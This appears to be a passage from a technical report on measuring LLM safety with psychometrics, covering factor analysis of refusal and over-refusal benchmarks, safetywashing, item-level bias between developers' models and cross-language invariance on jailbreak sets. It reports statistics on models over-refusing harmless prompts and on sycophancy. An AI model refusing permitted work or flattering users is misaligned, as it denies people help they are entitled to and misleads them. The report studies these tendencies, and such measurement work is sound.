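Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and each correlates at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of a set of harmless prompts. This is close to the pattern in the worked example, and it means that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The full set, *OR-Bench* (2024), has 80,000 prompts and was tested on 32 models. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *OR-Bench* found a correlation of 0.878 between safety and over-refusal.

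Models that commit fewer safety violations do not always over-refuse more. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot and found a correlation of −0.099 between violation and over-refusal rates, which is indistinguishable from zero. Over-refusal averaged only 11.9%, so there was less variation to explain. Hard over-refusal sets contain more borderline cases. For example, Zhang and colleagues included a prompt in their hard set only if at least ten of 30 models refused it. The trade-off may apply mainly to prompts like these.

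The other two factors, contextual harm and truthfulness, are less distinct than one would expect from their names. Contextual harm correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), so if AHB depended only on refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, their scores would be nearly uncorrelated. They correlate at −0.56, so at least one of the benchmarks must also depend on something else.

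### Two dimensions or three

The usual criteria give conflicting results on whether there is a third factor. Parallel analysis supports three factors when it matches the study's method of factor analysis, but only two when it is based on principal components, which tends to keep too few factors. RMSEA doesn't reach the threshold for close fit with any number of factors, a known problem when there are few benchmarks.

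Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked the result by fitting response models with one to four dimensions directly to the answers of the 134 models on 5,055 items, without first summarising each benchmark. They then tested how well each response model predicted the answers of models left out of the fit. The log-likelihood, which is higher for better predictions, rose by 14,718 with the second dimension, 6,794 with the third and about 2,300 with the fourth.

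These totals are large because they cover about 677,000 answers. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the response model assigned to the actual answers is 66% with one dimension and 68% with three. The improvement is far too consistent to be chance, but the extra dimensions change the prediction for a typical answer only slightly.

Another criterion, BIC, rewards fit to the data and penalizes each added parameter, with lower values being better. It is lowest with two dimensions. A third dimension improves the fit enough to lower BIC by about 22,600 points, but it also adds about 5,000 loadings. With 134 models, the penalty is about 4.9 points per loading, or roughly 24,700 in total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as their firm conclusion and say they can't decide between two and three.

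The number of models limits what any of these criteria can establish. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response matrices based on six benchmarks and found that the estimation tools able to handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when the set of models was small or its trait levels didn't follow a bell curve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found some instability when they fitted the two halves of their cohort separately. The 25 HarmBench items that discriminated most sharply in one half kept 76% of their discrimination in the other, compared with 68% on AdvBench. This instability is a bigger problem for the item-level analysis than for the benchmark-level estimates, which each draw on hundreds of items.

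Many of the models are also closely related. The full set of 192 includes 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family, and related models are likely to share training data and behaviors. Parallel analysis treats each model as an independent case, so it may make weak factors look better supported than they are.

### What the factors might really be

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked at which benchmarks loaded on each factor, then named the factors. In a post about the study, they say they "eyeballed" the names carefully and that the names need more validation.

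"Contextual harm" is the most doubtful. AdvBench is a set of openly harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's refusals. Health-ORSC-Bench consists mostly of harmless health questions that resemble harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues wrote these by having a language model reword 2,306 harmful prompts from seven older datasets, including AdvBench. The two benchmarks therefore share some source material, but it's hard to see how context relates to AdvBench.

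Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't specify which 200 Health-ORSC items they used, or whether a model passes them by refusing or by answering. The positive correlation with AdvBench (0.58) suggests that refusing counts as a pass on both. If the 200 items are harmless questions, a high score on them would then indicate over-refusal.

Both benchmarks also detect refusals by string matching, searching each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that". This method misses refusals phrased in unusual words, and it can count an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then complies. Models differ in how they phrase refusals, and that alone could make scores on the two benchmarks correlate.

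Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the third factor as a distinct trait because scores on AdvBench and Health-ORSC rise with refusal strictness but don't show the same trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard. A habit of using stock phrases could also produce this pattern. It would raise both string-matched scores without making a model any more likely to refuse the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. Rescoring the AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers with a language-model judge would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the factor disappeared, it was probably measuring phrasing.

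The three factors correspond to types of judge. Language models score all four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness group, string matching scores both in the contextual-harm group, and a classifier and a text-similarity score handle the remaining two. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter, since its two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356). But scoring alone can't easily explain refusal strictness, because that factor links benchmarks with opposite passing rules. A model that refuses more scores better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, as the trait predicts.

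Another weakness is that one factor has only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Three benchmarks that share a factor have three correlations between them, which is enough to determine their three loadings. Two benchmarks have only one correlation, and here loadings of 0.76 and 0.76 reproduce it as well as 0.64 and 0.91. Estimating the loadings therefore depends on how the two relate to the other benchmarks. If either benchmark were missing, the factor would be very hard to distinguish from variation specific to the remaining one.

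"Truthfulness" is also based on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which is about truth, and Do-Not-Answer, which covers 61 specific harms, including harmful medical advice. Their scores correlate at 0.52. Noise in the scoring probably weakens this correlation, because when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected some models' answers a second time, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. The scores may correlate because both benchmarks measure truthfulness, or because more capable models give better answers to both sets of prompts. The study's suite contained no capability benchmarks, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

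### Safety scores that follow general capability

Earlier evidence makes the capability explanation plausible. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores tracked general capability among the models of the time. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score using the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. It captured about 71% of the variation between their 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, orienting every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer.

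TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with the combined capability score. A typical capability benchmark would have a correlation of about 0.84, the square root of 0.71, so TruthfulQA behaved much like another capability test. ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, had a correlation of 0.82. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

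Other safety scores fell as capability rose:

- Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated with capability at between −0.28 and −0.43.
- Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's own opinion back to them, correlated at −0.67.
- WMDP, which rewards a lack of dangerous knowledge, correlated at between −0.81 and −0.88 in its three subject areas.

The correlations for the two halves of the bias test BBQ had opposite signs. The correlation was 0.77 when the prompt contained enough information to answer, and −0.37 when it did not and the model had to avoid guessing from a stereotype.

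A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure safety, since more capable models may really be more truthful. Ren and colleagues argued that a property like truthfulness would probably improve anyway as models advanced, so safety researchers should work on problems that would persist. They also cautioned that one can learn little about a benchmark's quality from a low correlation. Their chat models, all now old, ranged from a tiny Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range tends to make any correlation with capability look stronger.

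*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, went further by analysing reasoning and safety questions together. Ai2 used results from 100 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. It fitted a multidimensional response model without specifying which ability each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 found two dominant dimensions, which it labels general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time it repeated the analysis from scratch.

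The six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the reasoning dimension at between 0.67 and 0.97. The table gives the correlations for the ten safety benchmarks.

| Safety benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakTrigger | 0.27 | −0.91 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 | −0.87 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | −0.84 |
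| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs in the safety column come from an arbitrary choice of direction. Reversing the sign of every trait level and every discrimination on a dimension leaves all the predictions unchanged. Here, models that do well on the refusal benchmarks happen to be at the negative end, so the minus signs don't mean that the benchmarks reward unsafe behaviour, and only the sizes of the correlations matter.

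Six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful requests clearly share a safety dimension. BBQ scores are almost unrelated to it and correlate with reasoning about as strongly as some of the reasoning benchmarks do. To answer one BBQ question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who is who as well as avoid a stereotype about age. Ai2 concludes that a low BBQ score may reflect a model's reasoning more than its safety. That may not hold for both halves of the benchmark, since Ren and colleagues found opposite correlations for the two.

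WMDP also correlates with reasoning, but negatively, which agrees with the 2024 result. ToxiGen is only weakly related to either dimension, and because models average 92% on it, there is little variation to explain.

Two benchmarks combine prompts that measure different things. XSTest, which has roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, correlates about equally with the two dimensions. One of its harmless prompts, quoted in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, asks how to kill a Python process, so a model has to understand that "kill" means stopping a program. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful prompts, which are associated mainly with safety, and 250 harmless ones, which are associated mainly with reasoning. The harmless prompts have little effect on the overall average, since a model that refused every prompt would still pass 89% of the items.

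Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain over-refusal differently. In their analysis, OR-Bench-Hard measures the reverse of refusal strictness, whereas Ai2 associates harmless prompts partly or mainly with reasoning. Both could be right if refusals of harmless requests sometimes come from excessive caution and sometimes from misunderstanding, in proportions that depend on the prompts.

Some of the evidence for BenchMIRT has limits. The table correlates benchmark scores with trait levels that Ai2 estimated from those same benchmarks, so high correlations are partly a result of the method. Repeated analyses of the same data found the same dimensions, which shows that the fitting procedure is stable, but not that a different set of models would produce those dimensions.

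BenchMIRT also predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumed a model would do equally well on every question in a benchmark. This gain doesn't show that two dimensions are necessary, because the simpler method ignores differences in question difficulty, which a response model with a single dimension would account for. Ai2 found that the plain average score ranked models on held-out questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did.

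Ai2 notes that all of its models came out by March 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones. It also warns that the dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks. The same caution applies to the "truthfulness" factor, which came from a suite without reasoning tests. A simple check would be to add reasoning tests such as MMLU-Pro and MATH to that suite. If TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer then loaded on the same factor as those tests, "general capability" would be a better name for what they share.

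## Prompts that work differently for equally safe models

Correlations between whole benchmarks can point to a second trait but can't show which prompts depend on it. Psychometricians look for such prompts by comparing matched test takers from different groups.

### Invariance, impact and fairness

The formal definition of measurement invariance comes from Mellenbergh, one of the psychometricians behind the causal account of validity. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, worked out its consequences. For an item that a model either passes or fails, the definition is

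P(pass | θ, g) = P(pass | θ)

for every trait level θ and every group g, where the vertical bar means "given". Once we know a model's trait level, knowing which company built it should not improve our prediction of whether it passes. Meredith proved that this is equivalent to local independence between the answer and the group, the same condition that response models impose on pairs of items. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a failure of the equation for a single item.

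Invariance always concerns a particular grouping. Meredith warns that a test may be invariant between men and women but not once the analyst also divides them by age. Similarly, a benchmark could be invariant between open-weight and closed models but not between two companies' models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mostly discuss human personality and intelligence tests given to language models, but they also apply the definition of invariance to comparisons between models. They argue that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

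The groups can differ in θ by any amount and still satisfy the equation, so impact, a true difference in safety between the groups, can be large without any DIF. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish impact from DIF because of the need to "compare the comparable".

DIF is also distinct from unfairness. In *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"*, Warne, Yoon and Price (2014) list five meanings of test bias, with separate entries for differences in group averages, DIF and unequal consequences. Meredith defines fairness as a property of decisions, where a selection is fair if candidates with the same true performance have the same chance of being chosen, whatever their group. An item with DIF need not make a decision unfair, since another item may favour the other group by the same amount. And a hospital that used copyright prompts to choose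 a medical chatbot could treat a company unfairly even if none of the prompts had DIF.

DIF is uniform when the two groups' curves have the same slope but different difficulties, so the item is harder for one group at every trait level. It is non-uniform when the slopes differ. Suppose an item has b = 0 in both groups, but a = 2 in group A and 0.5 in group B. At θ = 1, models in group A pass 88% of the time and models in group B 62%. At θ = −1, they pass 12% and 38% of the time. The item favours group A among the safer models and group B among the less safe ones, so the two gaps could cancel out in an average over all models.

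### The Mantel-Haenszel test on one item

The most common test for DIF came from biostatistics, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test items. The analyst sorts the test takers into bands by trait level, compares the groups within each band, and pools the comparisons.

This example uses 60 hypothetical models from two companies, with ten from each company in every band. Each of the last two columns gives one company's passes multiplied by the other company's failures.

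| Trait band | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | A passes × B fails | A fails × B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| Middle | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| High | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 35 |

To get the common odds ratio, the analyst divides each product by the number of models in its band, adds up each column, and divides one sum by the other. Every band here has 20 models, so the division cancels out:

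α = 85/35 = 2.43

The odds of passing are the number of passes per failure. α would be 1 if both groups had equal odds in every band. Here, group A's odds are about 2.4 times those of equally safe models in group B. Where group B passes half the time, group A passes 71% of the time.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to its own difficulty scale:

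D = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.09

The minus sign means the item is harder for group B. ETS puts items into three classes, which this report calls negligible, moderate and large to avoid confusion with the two groups. DIF is negligible if the size of D is below 1 or D is not significantly different from zero. It is large if the size of D is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and moderate otherwise. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) translates odds ratios into probabilities, which makes these limits easier to judge. If one group passes half the time, a D of 1 means the other passes about 40% of the time, and a D of 1.5 means about 35%.

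At −2.09, the item looks like a clear case of large DIF, but 60 models are too few to establish it. If the companies didn't matter, group A's share of the passes would average 3 in the low band, 6 in the middle and 8.5 in the high band, or 17.5 in total. It actually has 20. The test statistic takes the difference of 2.5, subtracts a standard correction of 0.5, squares the result and divides by the variance expected from chance:

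(2.5 − 0.5)² / 3.04 = 1.32

Chance alone produces a value at least this large about a quarter of the time, and the usual threshold is 3.84. The 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 0.7 to 8. The ETS rules therefore classify this item as negligible, though there are too few models to tell whether it is. With the same pass rates, 120 models would give a statistic of 3.42, still below the threshold, and 180 models would give 5.56. Those figures apply to a single item chosen in advance. Testing 398 items at the usual threshold should produce about 20 false alarms, so it requires a stricter threshold and even more models.

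Educational testers rarely work with so few test takers. Zumbo and Witarsa call testing with up to 500 people per group moderate to small in scale. *DIF detection* summarises a comparison in which the Mantel-Haenszel test found differences between male and female groups of 1,000, but not when the researchers cut the groups to 100. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the ETS rule for large DIF often misses it even with large samples. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when an analysis flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of the flags may be false alarms.

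### The logistic-regression alternative

Bands are crude. If group A's models sit near the top of the low band and group B's near the bottom, group A will pass more items in that band because its models are safer, and impact will look like DIF. Logistic regression avoids this by using the matching score directly:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂G + β₃(s × G)

P is the chance of passing, s is the model's score, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the chance of passing depends only on the score. If β₃ is zero but β₂ is not, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ is not zero, the gap between the groups changes with the score. The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss this kind of DIF because opposite gaps in different score bands cancel.

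Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used both methods to compare students with chatbots. On a 22-question chemistry test, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 questions and logistic regression flagged 10. For logistic regression, the researchers also required the group terms to improve the fit by a minimum amount, so the two methods differed in their thresholds as well as their equations. To measure false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Since both groups were then students, any flagged question was a false alarm.

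The chatbot group contained 120 sets of answers, but they came from six chatbots that each took the test 20 times. Repeated runs show how much one chatbot's answers vary but provide little evidence about how other chatbots would answer, so they can't make up for having too few chatbots.

### How an unmodelled second trait produces DIF

An item can have the same parameters for every model and still show DIF. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts measure a tendency to refuse dangerous requests and half measure a tendency not to reproduce copyrighted text. Every item has a = 1 and b = 0. Company A's models are at 1 on the first trait and 0 on the second, and company B's are at 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Each company's models pass 73% of one half and 50% of the other, so all of them average 62%, but the two companies' models have different pass rates on every item.

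An analyst who matches on the average will treat these models as equally safe. But company A's odds of passing each dangerous request will be 2.72 times company B's, and the ratio will be reversed on each copyright prompt. Each gap is 2.35 on the ETS scale. If the analyst instead matches models on the copyright trait before comparing their answers to copyright prompts, the gap on those prompts disappears, because models at the same level of that trait have the same chance of passing, whoever built them.

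Two conditions have to hold for a second trait to produce DIF, as Ackerman and Ma (2024) explain in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*. The item must depend on the second trait, and groups matched on the first trait must still differ on the second. They call the remaining difference the expected conditional difference:

E(θ₂ | θ₁, group A) − E(θ₂ | θ₁, group B)

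E stands for the average. The difference can produce uniform DIF if it is the same at every level of θ₁, and non-uniform DIF if it changes with θ₁. Non-uniform DIF can occur even when the groups have the same average on both traits. In one of their cases, the traits correlate at 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, so the difference is 0.6θ₁, which is zero for an average test taker and has opposite signs above and below the average.

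Ackerman and Ma also describe a simulated 30-item test of two traits, with items ranging from those that measured only the first trait to those that measured only the second. The two groups of test takers differed by two standard deviations on each trait, in opposite directions. When the analysts matched test takers on total score, both DIF methods flagged 18 of the 30 items every time. The unflagged items were in the middle of the range and, like the total score, drew on the two traits in similar proportions. When the analysts matched on both traits, neither method flagged anything. The group differences were extreme and the analysts knew every test taker's true trait levels, so a real analysis won't give such a clean result.

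DIF can also arise when groups have identical distributions of both traits. In another simulation, two such groups solved a few items in different ways, with strength in one trait making up for weakness in the other for only one group. Three of these items were flagged in 65% to 85% of runs. Ackerman and Ma cite earlier work which found that matching on both traits does not remove this kind of DIF. Something similar could happen with a malware request hidden in a story, if one company's models refuse out of general caution and another's refuse only when they detect the malware.

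### HarmBench and the number of traits

Stewart and colleagues applied both approaches to HarmBench, using 81 models from HELM Safety and keeping 398 items. They first tested whether one trait could account for the answers, then looked for DIF between developers. They set aside three companion datasets as too easy: Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest.

HarmBench divides its 398 prompts by type as well as by harm domain. There are 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 "contextual" prompts that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted response models with a separate trait for either each prompt type or each of the seven harm domains, and allowed the traits to correlate. They also fitted exploratory versions in which every prompt could depend on every trait.

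To compare the fits, they hid a fifth of the answers, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. The log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the response model gave to the actual result. The last column converts the log-loss back to a typical (geometric mean) probability. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every answer would give a log-loss of about 0.63 and a typical probability of 53%.

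| Response model | Traits | Fitted quantities | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter (Rasch) | 1 | 479 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 877 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 1,275 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, exploratory | 3 | 2,631 | 0.284 | 75% |
| Rasch, by prompt type | 3 | 641 | 0.263 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, by prompt type | 3 | 1,039 | 0.258 | 77% |
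| Two-parameter, by harm domain | 7 | 1,363 | 0.255 | 77% |

The two-parameter fit with a single trait is clearly faulty. Stewart and colleagues report AIC values, which combine the fit to the training answers with a penalty for each fitted quantity. These values imply a training log-loss of about 0.47 for the two-parameter model and 0.31 for the Rasch model. Fitting noise would have lowered the training loss, so the software must have settled on poor parameter values.

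The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 therefore exaggerates the case for several traits. A fairer comparison is between the two Rasch models, where separating the prompt types lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. Stewart and colleagues' preferred three-trait model also predicted better than the best single-trait model, the three-parameter model, in all five splits. Within each split, the worst of its twenty fits from random starting points beat the best of the single-trait model's twenty. Even with the faulty fit excluded, one trait is not enough to explain the HarmBench results in this cohort.

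The number of traits needed is less clear. The exploratory models scored between 0.282 and 0.287 with two to ten traits. Seven harm-domain traits predicted only slightly better than three prompt-type traits, and the three-trait model did better on both AIC and BIC. But copyright is its own category in both schemes, so much of the improvement in each could come from separating the 100 copyright items from the rest.

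The correlations between traits support the same conclusion. Direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. In the seven-trait model, correlations among the harm domains other than copyright are often between 0.65 and 0.85, and their correlations with copyright are between 0.34 and 0.64. So a model that is good at refusing cybercrime requests is usually good at refusing misinformation requests too, but its behaviour on copyright, which probably depends mostly on memorisation, is harder to predict.

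They then removed the copyright items and compared a single trait with separate traits for direct and contextual requests. The second trait lowered log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278 and helped in all five splits, but the typical probability assigned to the observed response rose only from 75% to 76%. Both response models had two parameters per item, so a milder version of the earlier fitting problem could account for a gap this small. A Rasch comparison on the same items would help rule that out. The evidence for a separate copyright trait is strong, but the evidence that the remaining HarmBench items need more than one trait is much weaker. The rerun did not test whether the six remaining harm domains need their own traits.

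### DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic models

For the DIF analysis, Stewart and colleagues compared the two companies with at least eight models, OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11). They divided the models into three bands by estimated trait level and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for each item. They then simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the largest absolute log odds ratio in each. They flagged an item if its own value exceeded 95% of these maximums, which kept the chance of any false alarm in the whole set to about 5%. They also ran a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks extreme estimates.

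When they matched models on a single overall score, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the strict threshold. Only one item, a contextual prompt, exceeded it when they matched on a separate score for each prompt type. The table also gives results for a looser per-item threshold, which about 20 items should exceed by chance.

| Models matched on | Strict, Mantel-Haenszel | Strict, logistic | Looser, Mantel-Haenszel | Looser, logistic |
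|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 | 94 | 102 |
| Separate scores by prompt type | 1 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

This is roughly the pattern that a second trait would produce. The two companies' average pass rates are close, at 87% for OpenAI and 89% for Anthropic, but if their models have different strengths, matching on total score will pair models that aren't alike. The gap between closed and open-weight models is much larger, at 78% versus 51%, yet no item exceeded the strict threshold for DIF between them, so the gap is mostly impact, meaning a difference in the models' overall safety.

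At the looser threshold, matching by prompt type roughly halves the number of flagged items, but about 50 remain, more than twice the number expected by chance, so some differences between the companies may persist within each type. Matching by harm domain also leaves a few items flagged at the stricter threshold, mainly in cybercrime, where the Mantel-Haenszel test flags two items and logistic regression flags four.

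Matching within a category can also hide real differences between developers. If Anthropic had trained its models to be especially careful with song lyrics, and most copyright prompts asked for lyrics, its models would get higher copyright scores. The analyst would then compare them with OpenAI models that scored equally high on copyright, and the item-level results wouldn't show the effect of the training. They also wouldn't show that a judge was too harsh on one company's answers if it was too harsh on every copyright prompt. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they don't treat the drop from 13 flags to one as proof that the developers' models behave alike.

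Some of the 13 flags could come from poor trait estimates in the faulty single-trait fit. The two-parameter model was the paper's main response model, so it probably supplied both the overall scores used for matching and the simulated matrices used to set the threshold. Repeating the analysis with the Rasch estimates would show how many flags remain.

The groups are also very small, with an average of seven OpenAI models and fewer than four Anthropic models in each of three bands. The invented example had ten models per company in each band, and an odds ratio of 2.43 was still indistinguishable from chance. With so few models, only very large gaps can exceed the strict threshold, so either kind of matching would miss smaller ones. If all 11 Anthropic models pass an item that some OpenAI models fail, the odds ratio becomes zero or infinite, and a single changed verdict can alter it greatly.

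Many of the models are also closely related. The OpenAI group includes three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Anthropic group includes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. The simulations treated every model as independent, but related models tend to pass and fail the same items. This makes large gaps between companies more common than in the simulations, so some of the flags may be due to a few families of similar models.

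## Measurement invariance across languages

When an analyst compares languages instead of developers, the models stay the same but the prompts change. If a model passes 90% of the prompts in English and 75% in Swahili, it may be more willing to help with harmful requests in Swahili. But the translator may also have altered the requests, or the judge may misinterpret Swahili responses. Psychometricians faced this problem earlier with translated questionnaires, and they usually test for invariance in three stages.

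### What has to stay equal

The usual method fits the same factor model to every group, then constrains more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups. Each item has a loading on the factor and an intercept, which is the expected score on that item for someone who is average on the factor. Loadings correspond to discriminations in an item response model. In the two-parameter model, the intercept is −ab, where a is the discrimination and b is the difficulty, so if the discriminations are equal, equal intercepts mean equal difficulties.

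| Level | What must be equal in every language | Response-model counterpart | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the items belonging to each | Traits | Only the structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Discrimination | Relationships between traits |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Difficulty | Average trait levels |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that under metric invariance, a one-unit rise in the trait means the same thing in every group. A researcher could then ask whether refusal strictness and over-refusal are as closely related in Thai as in English. Determining whether models are safer in Thai than in English requires scalar invariance. Uniform differential item functioning (DIF) violates only scalar invariance, while non-uniform DIF also violates metric invariance.

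If even the configural level fails, the scores can't be compared at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found such a failure between people and language models. Human answers to a standard personality questionnaire separate into five factors, but those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did not, whether or not the models played assigned characters.

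Translated tests for people often pass the first two levels but fail the third, which requires equal intercepts. *Invariance and item bias of the Mental Health Continuum Short-Form* compared South African students who spoke Afrikaans, English, Sesotho and Setswana. Forcing the intercepts to be equal across languages lowered the fit index CFI by 0.013, just over the usual limit of 0.01. Allowing a single intercept to vary brought the drop back to the limit. When the students were grouped by campus or gender instead, the drop stayed within the limit even with all intercepts forced to be equal.

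The second level may be harder to meet with language models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted a separate item response model to each language version of two capability benchmarks, using just over 100 open language models. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages, they measured how similarly the items ranked across languages, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 are chance. Agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Noise probably doesn't explain the contrast, because within each language, estimates from two halves of the models agreed well. A problem that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore separate them poorly in Telugu, even if it is about equally hard there.

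### Anchors and the circle they create

Suppose every prompt is one unit harder in Swahili than in English. The answers will look exactly as they would if every model were one unit less safe in Swahili. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs anchor items, which are prompts assumed to work alike in both languages. Any difference on the anchors then counts as a difference in the models' behaviour, and the analyst compares the differences on the other prompts with it.

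Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, use five items with equal discriminations to show the effect of a bad anchor. The numbers below are differences between two groups, here two languages, in the log odds of passing at the same trait level.

| Prompt | True difference | Difference if prompt 5 is the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
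| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

Choosing prompt 5 makes three sound prompts look flawed and the worst prompt look perfect. It also raises the models' estimated average safety in the second language by 0.8. With that increase, the two columns predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can show that the second column is wrong.

Analysts usually pick anchors from the data under test. They calculate a DIF statistic for each item, keep the items with the lowest values as anchors, and repeat until the set stops changing. But each statistic depends on the current anchors, and the next anchors depend on the statistics. Wallin and Huang point out that the final set may be stable but still wrong. A common shortcut is to test each item against all the others, which assumes that DIF effects in opposite directions cancel. *Anchor Point Selection* reports that false alarms rise severely when they don't cancel.

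Another approach is to choose the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, the true differences total 1.4 and the misleading ones 2.6, so this rule picks the right column. It works here because the median true difference is zero. If prompt 3 had also shifted by 0.6, the median would have been 0.6, and the rule would have flagged the two remaining sound prompts as faulty. Wallin and Huang call this an assumption about how DIF is spread across items, which can't be justified from the answers alone.

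Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors. Relative to those anchors, an average of 48% of MGSM items and 32% of items from Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test, were significantly easier or harder than in English. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu had the highest share, at 63%. The exact percentages depend on the anchors, which were chosen using the same answers.

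### A response model for ten languages

The most detailed test on safety prompts, from May 2026, uses MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers ran 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses.

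The response model extends the two-parameter equation with three terms for language:

P = σ(a(θ + δ − b − γ − τ))

- θ is the model's safety.
- δ is the model-by-language shift, or how much safer this particular model is in this language than in English.
- b is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γ is the language's overall difficulty, which applies to every model and every prompt.
- τ is the prompt-by-language gap, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language after allowing for everything else.

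The discrimination a averaged 2.72. If a model passes a prompt with that discrimination 90% of the time in English, and δ and γ are zero, a gap of 0.46 (the median the researchers found) lowers the pass rate to 72%.

Only τ represents DIF, because it is the only term that lets one prompt behave differently from the rest. All three language terms are zero in English, so θ is in effect the model's level in English. The other two language terms are hard to tell apart. Raising every model's Swahili shift and Swahili's overall difficulty by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the priors determine how the effect is divided between them.

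The equation also gives each prompt the same discrimination in all ten languages, so it assumes metric invariance and tests only for scalar failures. The results on capability benchmarks give some reason to doubt that assumption.

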